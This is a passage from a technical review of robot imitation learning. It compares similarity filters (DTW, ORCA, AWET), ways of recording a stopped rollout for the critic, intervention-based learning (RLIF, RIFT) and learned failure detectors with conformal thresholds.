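Huey and colleagues propose a measure called ORCA (ordered coverage alignment) to fix both problems. It treats every demonstration frame as a subgoal and estimates the probability that the learner has reached all of them in order. The probability that rollout step $i$ occupies subgoal $j$ falls with the local distance between them:

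$$P_{ij}=e^{-\lambda\,c(i,j)}$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets how close counts as close. The coverage $C_{ij}$ of the first $j$ subgoals by step $i$ then follows from a recurrence:

$$C_{ij}=\max\{\,C_{i-1,j},\;\; C_{i,j-1}\,P_{ij}\,\}$$

The left-hand option keeps the coverage the learner had already achieved. The right-hand option applies when the learner has covered everything up to subgoal $j-1$ and is now at subgoal $j$. For the first subgoal, the coverage is the highest value of $P_{i1}$ so far. The reward at step $i$ is $C_{i,N-1}P_{iN}$, where $N$ is the last subgoal, so the learner has to cover all the earlier subgoals and then stay at the last one.

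With $\lambda=1$, the finished push in the example above ends with a reward of 1, and the stalled push ends with $e^{-4}$, about 0.02. The next table shows both measures for rollouts of the original demonstration (0, 1, 2, 3), where one unit is 10 centimetres.

| Rollout | DTW distance | ORCA reward at the last step |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitates: 0, 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Stalls, then jumps: 0, 1, 1, 1, 3 | 1 | 0.37 |
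| Backwards: 3, 2, 1, 0 | 8 | 0.007 |
| Never moves: 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 6 | 0.002 |
| Slips 20 cm sideways for three steps, returns and finishes | 6 | 1 |

Huey and colleagues tested ORCA on ten tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as closing a door and pushing a bottle with a stick. Each learner had one video demonstration. They mistimed it by keeping the first fifth at its original speed and making the rest five to ten times faster. They scored each policy by the number of steps on which the task counted as solved, divided by the expert's number.

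| Measure used as the reward | Mistimed demonstrations | Well-timed demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| DTW | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Optimal transport | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| TemporalOT | 0.11 | 0.43 |
| Checklist | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| ORCA alone | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| ORCA after training on TemporalOT | 0.50 | 0.57 |

The checklist is a simple hand-made rule that tracks one frame at a time and moves to the next when the similarity exceeds 0.9. On the mistimed videos, it beat DTW and both versions of optimal transport.

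DTW came last in both columns, although it is designed to handle differences in timing. It can match a slow rollout to a fast demonstration, but it gives the learner little reason to keep moving. ORCA's advantage on the mistimed videos comes from the measure itself, because starting with TemporalOT made almost no difference there. On the well-timed videos, ORCA alone did worse than optimal transport and scored highest only when it started with TemporalOT.

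All these tests used similarity as a reward rather than as a filter. A learner trained on a similarity reward moves towards whatever behaviour scores well, including stalling. With a filter such as AWET's, the learner is still trained on the task's reward, so if a stalled push passes the filter, the critic can learn from the low reward that stalling is a poor choice. The 0.01 for DTW therefore shows that DTW works badly as a reward, but it does not give the error rate of a DTW filter. The risk would be greater for a system that clones its accepted rollouts, because cloning uses no reward that could correct for the stall.

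### False acceptance: small differences that decide the outcome

A missed grasp may look almost identical to a successful one. Suppose a filter adds up the gripper's distance from the expert's path over 200 steps. One arm follows the expert exactly except for 20 steps, when it is a centimetre too far to the side and misses the block, for a total of 20 centimetres. Another arm picks up the block but is 3 millimetres off at every step, for a total of 60 centimetres. Any threshold that admits the successful attempt also admits the failed one.

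In the ORCA experiments, learners that failed in tests with varied timing usually reproduced the general motion of the demonstration but missed details, such as lining up the gripper with the object. Huey and colleagues suspect the cause is the image distance, which responds more to the large arm than to such details. They give a similar explanation for the pushing task, where the object is small in the image and no measure scored above 0.07 with mistimed videos.

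The bottle task shows that a learner can get partial credit for the most important step without performing it. Without the TemporalOT start, the ORCA learner went straight for the bottle and never picked up the stick. The arm begins close to the stick, so it already gets partial coverage of the frames that show the grasp. If, for example, the arm's image differed from the grasping frame by a distance of 0.1, then with $\lambda=1$, skipping the grasp would reduce the coverage by only about 10%.

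Adding the block's height or the finger opening to the comparison would help, but each is still one variable among many. Testing directly whether the fingers are holding something may be easier than finding a distance measure that clearly separates missed grasps from successful ones.

Learned features can produce a high similarity score when a rollout falls outside their training data. For a simulated humanoid, Huey and colleagues trained a network on 9,038 images to estimate the positions of its joints, and compared those estimates with the demonstration. In one rollout the robot began to fall, which took the images outside the network's training data. The network still estimated an upright posture, so the reward stayed high. They corrected this by using another network to detect unfamiliar images and scale down the reward. A filter built on learned features could fail in the same way, because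 the features are least reliable for the rollouts that have strayed furthest.

### False acceptance: a threshold set by the average

AWET's threshold is the mean distance over all pairs of demonstrations. This works poorly when the demonstrations fall into separate groups. Suppose 50 of them steer the block to the left of an obstacle and 50 to the right. Two demonstrations in the same group are 1 apart, and two from different groups are 10 apart. There are 2,450 pairs within the groups and 2,500 between them, so the threshold is

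$$S=\frac{2450\times 1+2500\times 10}{4950}\approx 5.5$$

A rollout at distance 5 from its nearest demonstration passes, even though it is five times as far away as the demonstrations in that group are from each other. Most of the threshold comes from the gap between the left and right routes, which is unrelated to how accurately the arm must follow either one.

A single bad recording can have a similar effect. If 99 demonstrations are all 1 apart and one more is 50 from each of them, the threshold rises from 1 to about 2. With 20 demonstrations, one such recording raises it to 5.9. Small sets of human recordings are therefore more vulnerable to this error than the 100 machine-made demonstrations Mohtasib and colleagues used.

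A more robust rule would set the threshold at some multiple of the median distance from each demonstration to its nearest neighbour. That median is 1 in all three examples, so a multiple of 2 would reject the rollout at distance 5. Unlike AWET's rule, this one requires someone to choose the multiple.

The mean can also be too small. If a machine expert starts every demonstration from the same position and acts without randomness, the recordings are nearly identical and the threshold is close to zero. The filter would then reject good rollouts for tiny deviations. In both cases the threshold depends on how varied the recordings are, which may not match the deviation that the task's physics and target allow.

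### Errors from judging half a rollout

If AWET's code follows its pseudocode and compares half-finished rollouts with complete demonstrations, the check can reject faithful copies and favour rollouts that rush. Take the demonstration 0, 1, 2, 3 again:

| Rollout at the half-way point | Distance to the full demonstration | Distance to the first half |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect copy: 0, 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Rushes to the end: 0, 3 | 2 | 2 |
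| Has not moved: 0, 0 | 6 | 1 |

The rushed rollout scores better than the perfect copy when each is compared with the full demonstration, because its last position is closer to the remaining part of the demonstration.

The effect grows with the length of the task. Take a 50-step push at one centimetre per step. If a rollout perfectly matches the first half of the demonstration and ends there, its last position is matched with the 25 remaining demonstrated positions, which are 1 to 25 centimetres away, giving a total distance of 325 centimetres. A complete rollout that runs 5 centimetres to one side throughout has a total distance of only 250 centimetres.

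AWET's learners improved with the filter, so the check cannot have rejected everything. Either the code cuts the demonstrations, or the demonstrations varied enough to make the threshold loose. Anyone reusing the method needs to know which is true before interpreting a rejection.

Shortening a demonstration to the length of an attempt only helps if it keeps the right part. One option that Correia and Alexandre considered for DEFENDER compares an attempt of length $L$ with the last $L$ steps of a recording. This makes sense for unsafe recordings, because their final steps show a crash. With a safe recording, however, the attempt 0, 1, which perfectly copies the recording's start, would be compared with 2, 3. Its distance would be 4, larger than from the full demonstration.

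### False rejection: recoveries and better routes

The last two rows of the ORCA table show why recoveries are a problem for DTW. In one rollout, the block slips 20 centimetres sideways, and the arm brings it back and completes the push. In the other, the arm never moves. Both have a distance of 6, so no threshold can keep the recovery and remove the idle rollout. The recovery is probably the most valuable rollout in the table, because it shows how to return from a state that the demonstrations lack.

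ORCA gives the recovery a perfect score because coverage never decreases once the learner has achieved it. For the same reason, nothing that happens between subgoals affects the score. An arm that leaves the path, knocks over a glass and then finishes the push also ends with a score of 1. A filter based on ordered coverage would therefore reject fewer recoveries but accept more harmful detours.

The coverage score could also produce false rejections, because it is a product over all the frames. With 100 frames and a probability of 0.98 for each, the coverage is only 0.13, so a threshold that suits a short demonstration would be too strict for a long one. And if the learner cannot physically reach a demonstrated position, that frame lowers every rollout's score. Huey and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails when a demonstration contains unreachable subgoals.

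A similarity score can rank a better solution below a failure. Suppose the expert pushes the block along a cautious curve that runs 10 centimetres away from the straight line for 100 steps. If the learner discovers the straight push, its total distance from the demonstration is at least 1,000 centimetres, compared with 20 for the missed grasp described above. A filter strict enough to remove the missed grasp would also remove the straight push and prevent the learner from making this improvement.

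How often learners find such improvements depends on the task, but some gains are large. In the tests with mistimed videos, ORCA's learner scored 1.25 on the bottle task, which means it kept the task solved for 25% more steps than the expert did. Without the TemporalOT start, it scored 1.60 on opening a door. These learners were rewarded for following the demonstrated frames, so they probably gained more by moving faster than by finding a new route. DTW tolerates a change of pace along the same path fairly well, so new routes are the greater concern.

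None of these examples shows how often a filter wrongly rejects rollouts on a real task. The closest measured result comes from DEFENDER, in which some filters were so strict that the hopping robot learned almost nothing.

### False rejection: new starting positions and goals

A rollout can be far from every demonstration before the robot moves, because the block starts somewhere new. This is likely when people provide the demonstrations, since they tend to record the easy cases.

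Kuang, Manso and Vogiatzis (2025), in *Goal-based Self-Adaptive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, measured how narrow demonstration data can be. A person used a motion-tracking device to control a simulated robot hand and rotate a block to a different target orientation in each attempt. Most of the 200 successful recordings involved short rotations, and very few involved the difficult long ones. On average, the block was at its target for only 24% of a recording, compared with 85% for a well-trained agent.

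They then trained several learners on this task. One had no demonstrations. Another, Goal-GAIL, received extra reward for behaviour that a classifier could not distinguish from the expert's. Goal-GAIL learned faster with the recordings in the middle of training, but it slowed down later and finished below the learner without demonstrations. A method that mixed the recordings into its training batches had the same problem, and its final result was much lower.

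Goal-SAGAIL, their own method, lets the expert data grow. When the learner succeeds, the method looks for the demonstration with the most similar task. It measures this by adding the distance between the two starting positions to the distance between the two goals:

$$d=d(g_{\text{start}},\,g^{E}_{\text{start}})+d(g_{\text{target}},\,g^{E}_{\text{target}})$$

Goal-SAGAIL compares each successful attempt with the nearest demonstration. If the distance between them is within a threshold, the attempt joins the expert data only if it earned a higher return. If the distance is larger, the attempt joins without further checks, because no demonstration is similar enough for comparison. AWET, by contrast, treats a large distance as a reason to discard a rollout.

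With the human recordings, Goal-SAGAIL learned faster than the other two methods that used demonstrations, and it matched the final performance of the learner that used none. It also learned faster than the alternatives on four tasks with machine demonstrations, though only slightly faster than Goal-GAIL on one of those tasks.

The threshold for tasks that involve moving a block to a target was 0.02, or two centimetres if the simulator measures in metres. If starts and targets can lie anywhere in a square 30 centimetres wide, more than 99.9% of their combinations are farther than the threshold from all ten demonstrations for these tasks. Almost every early success would then join the expert data without any comparison of returns. Kuang and colleagues did not test the two admission rules separately, but the rule that skips this comparison probably accounted for nearly all admissions on these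 tasks.

This result does not show that a DTW filter would have failed on the same tasks, because Goal-SAGAIL's distance compares only starts and goals, not the paths between them, and the method also uses information about which attempts succeeded. The paper's text requires a success check, but its pseudocode omits it, so an implementation that followed the pseudocode literally would add failed attempts at unfamiliar goals to the expert data. Dissimilarity is a poor reason to reject a successful rollout, but it may still be a useful warning while the outcome is unknown.

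### Choosing data because it is different

SAFECAST uses DTW with the inequality reversed, so that it discards near-duplicates. In their simulator, Rajaprakash and colleagues accept a new rollout only if it is at least 0.02 away, averaged over matched pairs, from every accepted rollout with the same task and outcome. This rule would reject a rollout that follows a known path almost exactly, although the same rollout would be ideal under AWET.

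A filter for policy training could use both limits, removing rollouts that are too far from the demonstrations and rollouts that repeat what is already in the buffer. The SAFECAST experiments do not directly support this combination, because their main comparisons tested the added data without isolating the DTW step.

A rollout can differ from the existing data without being useful. The detector improved when its training data included scenes with distracting objects and reworded instructions. But when Rajaprakash and colleagues pooled these with many other kinds of variation, it generally did worse than with those two alone.

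Another approach estimates how each demonstration affects the policy's results instead of measuring similarity. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) does this with a method called CUPID, which uses *influence functions* to estimate how a model would change if one training example had more or less weight, without retraining it each time. CUPID traces the policy's successes and failures back to individual demonstrations so that an engineer can decide which ones to keep.

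Similarity and influence can favour different recordings. The hundredth copy of an easy push closely resembles successful rollouts but may have almost no influence, while one awkward recording of a turned block may prevent many failures. However, measuring influence requires rollouts with known outcomes, so it is better suited to selecting data between training rounds than to deciding whether to stop an arm mid-attempt.

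### The cost of each mistake changes during training

Suppose a filter wrongly removes 20% of useful rollouts and keeps 20% of bad ones. Early in training, only 100 of 1,000 rollouts might be useful. The filter keeps 80 of them along with 180 bad ones, which raises the useful share of the data from 10% to 31%. Later, when 900 of 1,000 rollouts are useful, the same filter raises the share from 90% to 97% but throws away 180 useful rollouts to remove 80 bad ones.

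The error rates would probably change during training too. As a learner improves on the expert, more of its good rollouts differ from the demonstrations, so false rejections should become both more common and more harmful. AWET computes its threshold before practice begins and never loosens it. Goal-SAGAIL avoids part of this problem because its reference set grows with the learner, but growing the set is safe only because successful attempts can be identified.

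## What does an agent learn from being stopped?

Even with a perfect filter, the designer must decide what the learner should record when the filter stops a rollout. AWET discards the whole rollout, while DEFENDER keeps the earlier steps and gives the blocked action a low reward. The critic learns from these records, so a poor choice can steer the policy away from useful behaviour, or even towards being stopped.

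### Four ways to record a stop

In the last step before a stop, the arm takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and reaches state $s'$. Normally the critic's target is $r+\gamma V(s')$, where $V(s')$ is its estimate of the future reward from $s'$. If the learner discards the rollout, the step has no target. A *termination* means that no reward can follow, so the target is just $r$. A *truncation* means that the attempt could have continued, so the target remains $r+\gamma V(s')$. An engineer can also subtract a penalty $p$ from either target.

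Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the task would otherwise go on indefinitely. If every step earns 1, the future from any state is worth $1+0.9+0.81+\dots=10$. If every step costs 1, it is worth −10. With accurate estimates and a penalty of 5, the targets are:

| Record of the stop | Target | Every step earns 1 | Every step costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard | none | no update | no update |
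| Termination | $r$ | 1 | −1 |
| Truncation | $r+\gamma V(s')$ | 10 | −10 |
| Termination with penalty | $r-p$ | −4 | −6 |
| Truncation with penalty | $r-p+\gamma V(s')$ | 5 | −15 |

When every step earns a reward of 1, termination removes a future return of 10 (9 after one step of discounting), so it acts as a large unintended penalty. When every step earns −1, termination avoids a loss of the same size, and the policy learns to get stopped as soon as possible. A penalty for being stopped would have to exceed 9 to correct this. With a penalty of 5, stopping gives a return of −6, which is still better than the −10 from continuing. DEFENDER's rule of assigning the task's lowest reward would also fail here if the stop counted as a termination, since the lowest reward is −1.

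In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) turned these two cases into a test for imitation algorithms. The learner can alternate between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state that ends the attempt. They tested three implementations of GAIL, which rewards the learner for steps that a classifier cannot tell from the expert's. Two implementations matched the expert when the reward for every step was 1 but did worse than random when it was -1. The third had the opposite bias. An algorithm can therefore look skilled just because its bias suits the task.

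Similarity rewards can bias an agent for or against ending an episode because their sign is often fixed. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the expert reaches a goal in two steps. Under a common GAIL reward that is never negative, the expert's route scores about 0.77. A route that goes back to the start once and repeats the first step scores 1.06, so the learner gains by looping near the expert's states. The paper fixes this by learning a reward for the state after the episode ends instead of assuming that it is zero.

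With a sparse reward, the effect of termination changes during training. If the only reward is 1 for success, $V(s')$ is near zero early in training, so ending the attempt barely lowers the value target. Once the critic estimates 0.8 for the same state, termination lowers the target by 0.72 (with a discount factor of 0.9), so a wrong stop discourages behaviour that has started to work.

### Is a filter's stop a termination?

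The standard definitions don't quite settle what an agent learns from being stopped. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), which describes a widely used software library for reinforcement learning, defines a termination as an end that depends on the state reached, and a truncation as an end that depends on time. In its example of a race with a fixed number of laps, the car can cross the line at a speed that would make it crash a moment later if the finish is a termination, but has to drive as though the race continued if the finish is a truncation.

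Under this definition, a filter's stop would count as a termination because it depends on what the arm has done, even though the block and the arm could have carried on moving. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) offers a more useful rule, under which the agent drops the future value only when the environment itself ends the task and keeps it after any other cut-off. With this rule, a simulated hopping robot trained in attempts of 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps.

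If the learner records a filter's stops as terminations, its critic would estimate only the reward up to the first stop, rather than success at the task. That estimate would be wrong as soon as the policy ran without the filter. *ReBound* (2026), a study of fast driving, describes the same effect for collisions, where the critic estimates only the reward up to the first collision.

Terminating on DTW distance can also give the critic conflicting targets, because the distance depends on the whole path and the critic usually sees only the current state. Suppose two rollouts reach the same state and take the same action, but only the first is stopped, because of an earlier detour. In the example where every step earns 1, termination gives that state-action pair a target of 1 in the first rollout and 10 in the second. If the two are equally common, the critic settles near 5.5, which is wrong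 for both. Pardo and colleagues describe the same conflict for learners that cannot observe how much time remains. Truncation gives a target of 10 in both rollouts.

*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a middle course between the two labels by letting the attempt continue after a violation but shrinking the value of what follows. The target becomes $r+\gamma\alpha V(s')$ with $\alpha=e^{-\lambda c}$, where $c$ is the size of the violation and $\lambda$ sets the strictness. A similarity filter could use the distance beyond its threshold as $c$. With $\lambda c=0.5$, the target is 6.5 when every step's reward is 1 and −6.5 when it is −1. This is smoother than termination, but it still rewards violations in tasks with negative rewards.

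### What the critic cannot see

Discarding avoids both distortions because it never trains the critic to value the future at zero. But it also removes the evidence about where the rejected actions lead, so a learner like AWET's may keep repeating them.

Discarding only some rollouts can be worse, because it biases the data that remain. Suppose a hard push succeeds half the time, and the filter discards 90% of its failures because they look nothing like the expert's behaviour. The buffer then receives 5 failures for every 50 successes, so the critic learns from data in which the hard push succeeds 91% of the time. If a gentle push succeeds 80% of the time and its failures are similar enough to the expert's behaviour to pass the filter, the critic wrongly ranks the hard push above it.

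Truncation keeps the last step but relies on an estimate of $V(s')$. After an ordinary time limit, other rollouts usually pass through the same state and continue, which provides data to correct the estimate. A filter that always stops at the same boundary removes that data. If the true value beyond the boundary is 0 and the critic's estimate is 5, the last step keeps a target of 4.5 however often the arm goes there. A penalty can push the policy back, but the engineer has to choose its size without knowing the error.

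### Learning only to avoid stops

Some methods use the stop as the only learning signal. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives a reward of −1 for the step before an expert intervenes and 0 for every other step. The method needs neither a task reward nor good corrections from the expert, but it assumes that the expert intervenes more often when the policy acts badly.

Their simulations show how much depends on that assumption. One simulated expert usually intervened when a separate value function rated its own action clearly above the learner's. Another intervened at random. On a scale where 100 is the score of a strong reference policy, the weakest experts produced these results:

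| Task | Value-based interventions | Random interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating a pen with a robot hand | 64 | 28 |
| Walker2d | 103 | 19 |
| Hopper | 108 | 75 |

The Walker2d expert could itself score only about 20. When Luo and colleagues replaced the expert's value function, the learner's score fell from 103 to 67 with a mediocre replacement and to 34 with a poor one. They also tested the method with a person and a real robot arm. The arm learned to insert a peg with a 1.5-millimetre tolerance in about 20 minutes, succeeding in all 20 test trials, and it unfolded a cloth in 95% of trials.

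In these experiments the expert could take over for a few steps, and those steps entered the data without a penalty. This probably explains why random interventions by the strongest Walker2d expert still produced a score of 107. A filter that only stops the arm doesn't add corrective steps from an expert to the data.

In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa removed the takeovers and left only an emergency stop. In one test, a simulated spacecraft had to land, and the stop triggered if it descended too fast near the ground. The RLIF learner avoided stops by staying away from the ground, so it never landed.

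They explain this geometrically. Suppose an arm can only push the block to the target, wait, or shove the block off the table. Each policy is a mixture of the three, so it is a point in a triangle with one behaviour at each corner. If the filter stops every shove and nothing else, the stop rate equals the share of shoves. It is zero along the edge between pushing and waiting, so by this measure a policy that always waits is as good as one that always pushes. If the filter also stopped the arm whenever it waited, only the policy that always pushes would have a stop rate of zero.

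The full argument replaces the three behaviours with every possible pair of state and action. Each policy spends some share of its discounted time on each pair, and the achievable combinations of shares form a many-dimensional solid with flat sides. The stop rate is a weighted sum of these shares, so its lowest value occurs at a corner, along an edge or across a whole side. Pronovost and colleagues call a stopping rule informative if all the policies with the lowest stop rate do about equally well at the task. Otherwise, avoiding stops doesn't determine what the agent should do. They also prove that when several policies tie for the lowest stop rate, no fixed way of choosing among them is best for every task.

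### Staying close to the prior policy

Their remedy, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), uses the prior policy $\pi_0$ to choose among the behaviours that avoid stops. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\Big(-\phi(s_t,a_t)-\omega\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid s_t)\big]\Big)\right]$$

where $\phi$ is the probability of a stop and $\omega$ sets the cost of departing from the prior policy. Suppose the cloned arm pushes 60% of the time, waits 30% and shoves 10%. With a very small $\omega$, RIFT removes the shoves and keeps the other two in proportion, giving 67% pushing and 33% waiting. RLIF's underlying algorithm favours varied actions instead, which would give 50% each.

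RIFT learned to land with the same rule about fast descents. When Pronovost and colleagues extended the rule to stop some of the expert's normal descents too, RIFT found a slower approach that neither the expert nor the prior policy had used. It sometimes circled back for a second attempt. A filter that wrongly rejects some expert behaviour therefore does not necessarily make a task impossible, as long as it allows another way to complete the task.

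The method can only use what the prior policy contains. Pronovost and colleagues trained a prior policy with the stop signal as its only information about landing. It succeeded nearly half the time, and RIFT barely changed that rate. Some RIFT policies also crashed into the ground when the stopping rules were based on horizontal motion and did not cover that danger.

RIFT keeps the last step of a stopped rollout and treats the stop as a truncation with a penalty of 1. To test this choice, Pronovost and colleagues set the penalty to zero and recorded the stops as terminations. The policy learned to avoid stops and its success rate collapsed, though it should have stayed close to the prior policy because no reward favoured any change. The critic evidently assigned a positive value to continuing, as in the example where every step earns 1.

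### Late, false and missed stops

For the main tests, Pronovost and colleagues simulated the supervisor with an optimal policy. It stopped the spacecraft whenever an action's estimated value fell too far below that of the best action. They then delayed the stop by a fixed number of steps and measured how often the trained policies landed successfully without the supervisor:

| Delay in steps | RLIF | RIFT |
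|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| 32 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 64 | 0.02 | 0.99 |

RLIF likely failed because its penalty fell on an action that had nothing to do with the mistake. Discounting cannot explain the failure, because with the discount factor of 0.99 used here, a penalty 32 steps later keeps nearly three quarters of its size. AWET's half-way check can cause similar delays, so penalising only the last step before the check would be a poor way to extend AWET.

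Another experiment added random errors to the supervisor's decisions. In the half of the table on false stops, the error rate is the chance of at least one false stop during a whole successful attempt, whereas in the half on missed stops, it is the chance of a miss at each step that should trigger a stop.

| Error rate | False stops: RLIF | False stops: RIFT | Missed stops: RLIF | Missed stops: RIFT |
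|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.99 |
| 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.95 |

Missed stops hardly affected RIFT. Missing 90% of them shrinks the average penalty from 1 to 0.1, but the penalty still falls on the same actions. A false stop does more damage because it also removes the rest of the attempt from the data. RIFT still succeeded 91% of the time when 90% of good attempts ended in a false stop, but its advantage over RLIF disappeared when 99% did. These rates are less extreme than they look, because a chance of about 1% of a false stop at each step would end 90% of 200-step attempts.

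Two studies measured how often automatic rules wrongly stop a language model. One of them, *ESPO* (2026), cuts off a model's reasoning during training when the reasoning seems to have gone wrong. On average, it cut off 2.7% of all attempts in a batch even though they would have reached a correct answer, but training still improved overall. Its rule tends to react late when the model is confidently wrong.

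*Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning* (2025) isolated the harm by randomly cutting off good attempts after three of ten possible turns. The more often attempts were cut off, the less credit the early exploratory actions received, because the later steps that would have shown their value were missing. A robot's recovery is similar, since the first corrective movement may earn no reward until the block is back on course.

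### What changes when there is a task reward

The Lunar Lander experiments gave the learner no reward for landing, whereas AWET and DEFENDER use a task reward. *Mo' States Mo' Problems* (Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa, 2019) is a closer comparison for those two methods. Its automatic stop, built from the states in expert rollouts, ended an attempt with no further reward as soon as the learner left those states.

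Every reward in their analysis is between 0 and 1, so an agent can never gain reward by being stopped. They prove that the best policy under the stopping rule loses at most $\xi H$ compared with the expert, where $H$ is the number of steps and $\xi$ is the sum, over all excluded states, of the expert's chance of visiting each one. With 200 steps and $\xi=0.01$, the loss is at most 2 out of a possible 200.

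In a slippery grid world, excluding the half of the states that the expert was least likely to visit made learning much faster and the final result only slightly worse. On HalfCheetah, a rule stopped the robot when any state variable left the range seen in good rollouts. Many learners trained without this rule ended up scooting along upside down. The rule prevented this, and learners trained with it ran faster. This is fairly direct evidence that an automatic stop can help when a task reward is present, though the rule used ranges of states rather than DTW.

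The rule still allows a robot to stand still, because the expert's starting position is a permitted state. Ainsworth and colleagues suggest permitting each state only at the times when the expert visits it, or limiting the number of visits. A task reward also discourages standing still, but a large penalty for being stopped can outweigh it. Suppose a successful push earns 1, the arm succeeds 20% of the time, and the filter stops every failure. With a penalty of 1, trying earns $0.2-0.8=-0.6$ on average, so standing still is better. With a penalty of 0.1, trying earns 0.12. Trying is better than standing still only if the penalty is below 0.25 at this success rate, or below 4 once the arm succeeds 80% of the time.

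*Res-HIL* (2026), which trains robot hands with human interventions, limits its penalty for this reason. It penalises only the first few interventions in each attempt and scales the penalty so that it does not overwhelm the reward for success. It spreads each penalty over the last few steps before the intervention, with the largest share on the final step. *UniIntervene* (2026) also combines task reward with a penalty for each intervention, but a learned module triggers the interventions.

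The arithmetic of termination and truncation also applies to a similarity filter, because it depends only on the critic's target. The success rates do not carry over, because Pronovost and colleagues' main supervisor evaluated actions by their effect on future reward, whereas a DTW filter measures their resemblance to the expert's. A straight push that works better than the expert's curved one would pass the supervisor's test but could fail the filter's.

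The results on false stops may also be too optimistic for a filter that uses a distance threshold. The simulated errors were random, so even at an error rate of 0.9, about one good attempt in ten ran to the end. A distance threshold makes the same error every time. If it rejects the straight push once, it rejects every later copy, and the critic never receives the reward at the end. Letting a random tenth of the flagged rollouts continue would restore some of that data, but on a real arm some of those rollouts would be dangerous.

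## Do learned failure detectors stop rollouts better than a fixed distance?

A straight push fails a distance test because it leaves the expert's curve, even though the block reaches the target. A detector that could predict the outcome would let the push continue. Roboticists have built several such detectors. Most raise an alarm when a trained policy is about to fail, and a few cut rollouts short during training. Learned detectors have usually beaten simple distances, but the published comparisons don't include DTW.

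### Unfamiliar is not the same as failing

How much a rollout differs from the demonstrations doesn't reliably indicate whether it will fail, as the straight push and a missed grasp that looks familiar both show. *SAFE* (2025) divides existing detectors along this line. Some treat any departure from successful attempts as a failure, while others, including SAFE itself, learn from labelled successes and failures.

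Learning from failures answers the second question more directly, but it requires collecting failures. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, object that causing failures deliberately can endanger the robot and its surroundings, and that a robot can fail in too many ways to record them all. But according to *PREFAIL* (2026), detectors trained only on successes tend to flag attempts as failures too early.

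One remedy is to count only unfamiliarity that matters for the task. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) tracks how well a robot performs in its new surroundings, so a change in lighting triggers an alarm only if performance suffers. *RAFAIL* (2026) counts an unfamiliar relationship, such as an unusual distance between gripper and block, only if a network rates it as important at the current stage.

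Römer and colleagues raise an alarm only when the robot's observations are unfamiliar and its actions are uncertain. They measure unfamiliarity with *random network distillation*. A network with fixed random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce those numbers using observations from successful attempts. The second network usually gets the numbers wrong on observations unlike any in its training data, so the size of its error is used as the unfamiliarity score.

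The combined detector measures uncertainty by sampling many possible plans from the policy and computing their entropy. Variance would be misleading when the policy has more than one good option. For example, if half the plans steer a block left around an obstacle and half steer it right, the variance is large even though both routes are good. The entropy stays fairly low because the plans form two tight clusters. In five simulated and real environments, the combined detector was more accurate and faster than earlier methods.

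Requiring both signals reduces false alarms, but a failure that triggers only one of them goes unnoticed. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, adapted both signals to a simulated surgical robot. Neither signal raised an alarm in any of the 20 attempts in which a needle slipped in the gripper. Their own detector, which learns how the camera image normally changes after a given series of commands, caught all 20 slips with a wrist camera and 15 with a fixed camera.

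### Setting an alarm threshold without failures

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) splits failure detection into a score and a threshold. The score comes from a network trained only on successful demonstrations. For logpZO, the paper's best score, the network learns to turn familiar observations into random noise with a known distribution. An observation gets a high score if the network maps it far from the centre of that distribution.

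The threshold comes from *conformal calibration*, which uses a separate set of successful rollouts. The surgical study uses its simplest form. Record the highest score in each of $N$ successful rollouts and sort these peaks from lowest to highest. For a chosen false-alarm rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the peak at position

$$\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose 19 successful pushes have peak scores of which the two highest are 7.5 and 8.2. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, the position is $20\times 0.95=19$, so the threshold is 8.2. For 10%, the position is 18 and the threshold is 7.5. With only ten successful pushes, a rate of 5% would require the eleventh of ten peaks, so the engineer must collect more or accept more false alarms.

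If the next successful push comes from the same conditions as the 19 others, its peak is equally likely to have any rank among the 20, so it exceeds all the others with probability 1/20, or 5%. This is an average over possible calibration sets, and the false-alarm rate from a single small set can be higher. With 19 rollouts, there is about a 14% chance that the true rate is above 10%.

The guarantee also doesn't cover how many failures the detector catches. A random score would satisfy it and catch about 5% of failures. Detection depends entirely on the score, and a DTW distance could serve as that score. An engineer could run the cloned policy until it had succeeded 19 times, measure each success's distance to the nearest demonstration, and use the largest distance as the filter's threshold. Unlike AWET's average gap between demonstrations, this threshold would have a known false-rejection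 rate for the current policy. It would still reject the straight push if none of the 19 successes had used that route.

Xu and colleagues use a threshold that changes during an attempt, since scores are often naturally higher at some stages than at others. They compared nearly all their learned scores with a simple distance, using the same kind of threshold for both. To compute this distance, they grouped the features of the demonstrated observations into 64 clusters and measured how far a new observation was from the nearest cluster centre. This is a coarse version of the nearest-state distance described earlier.

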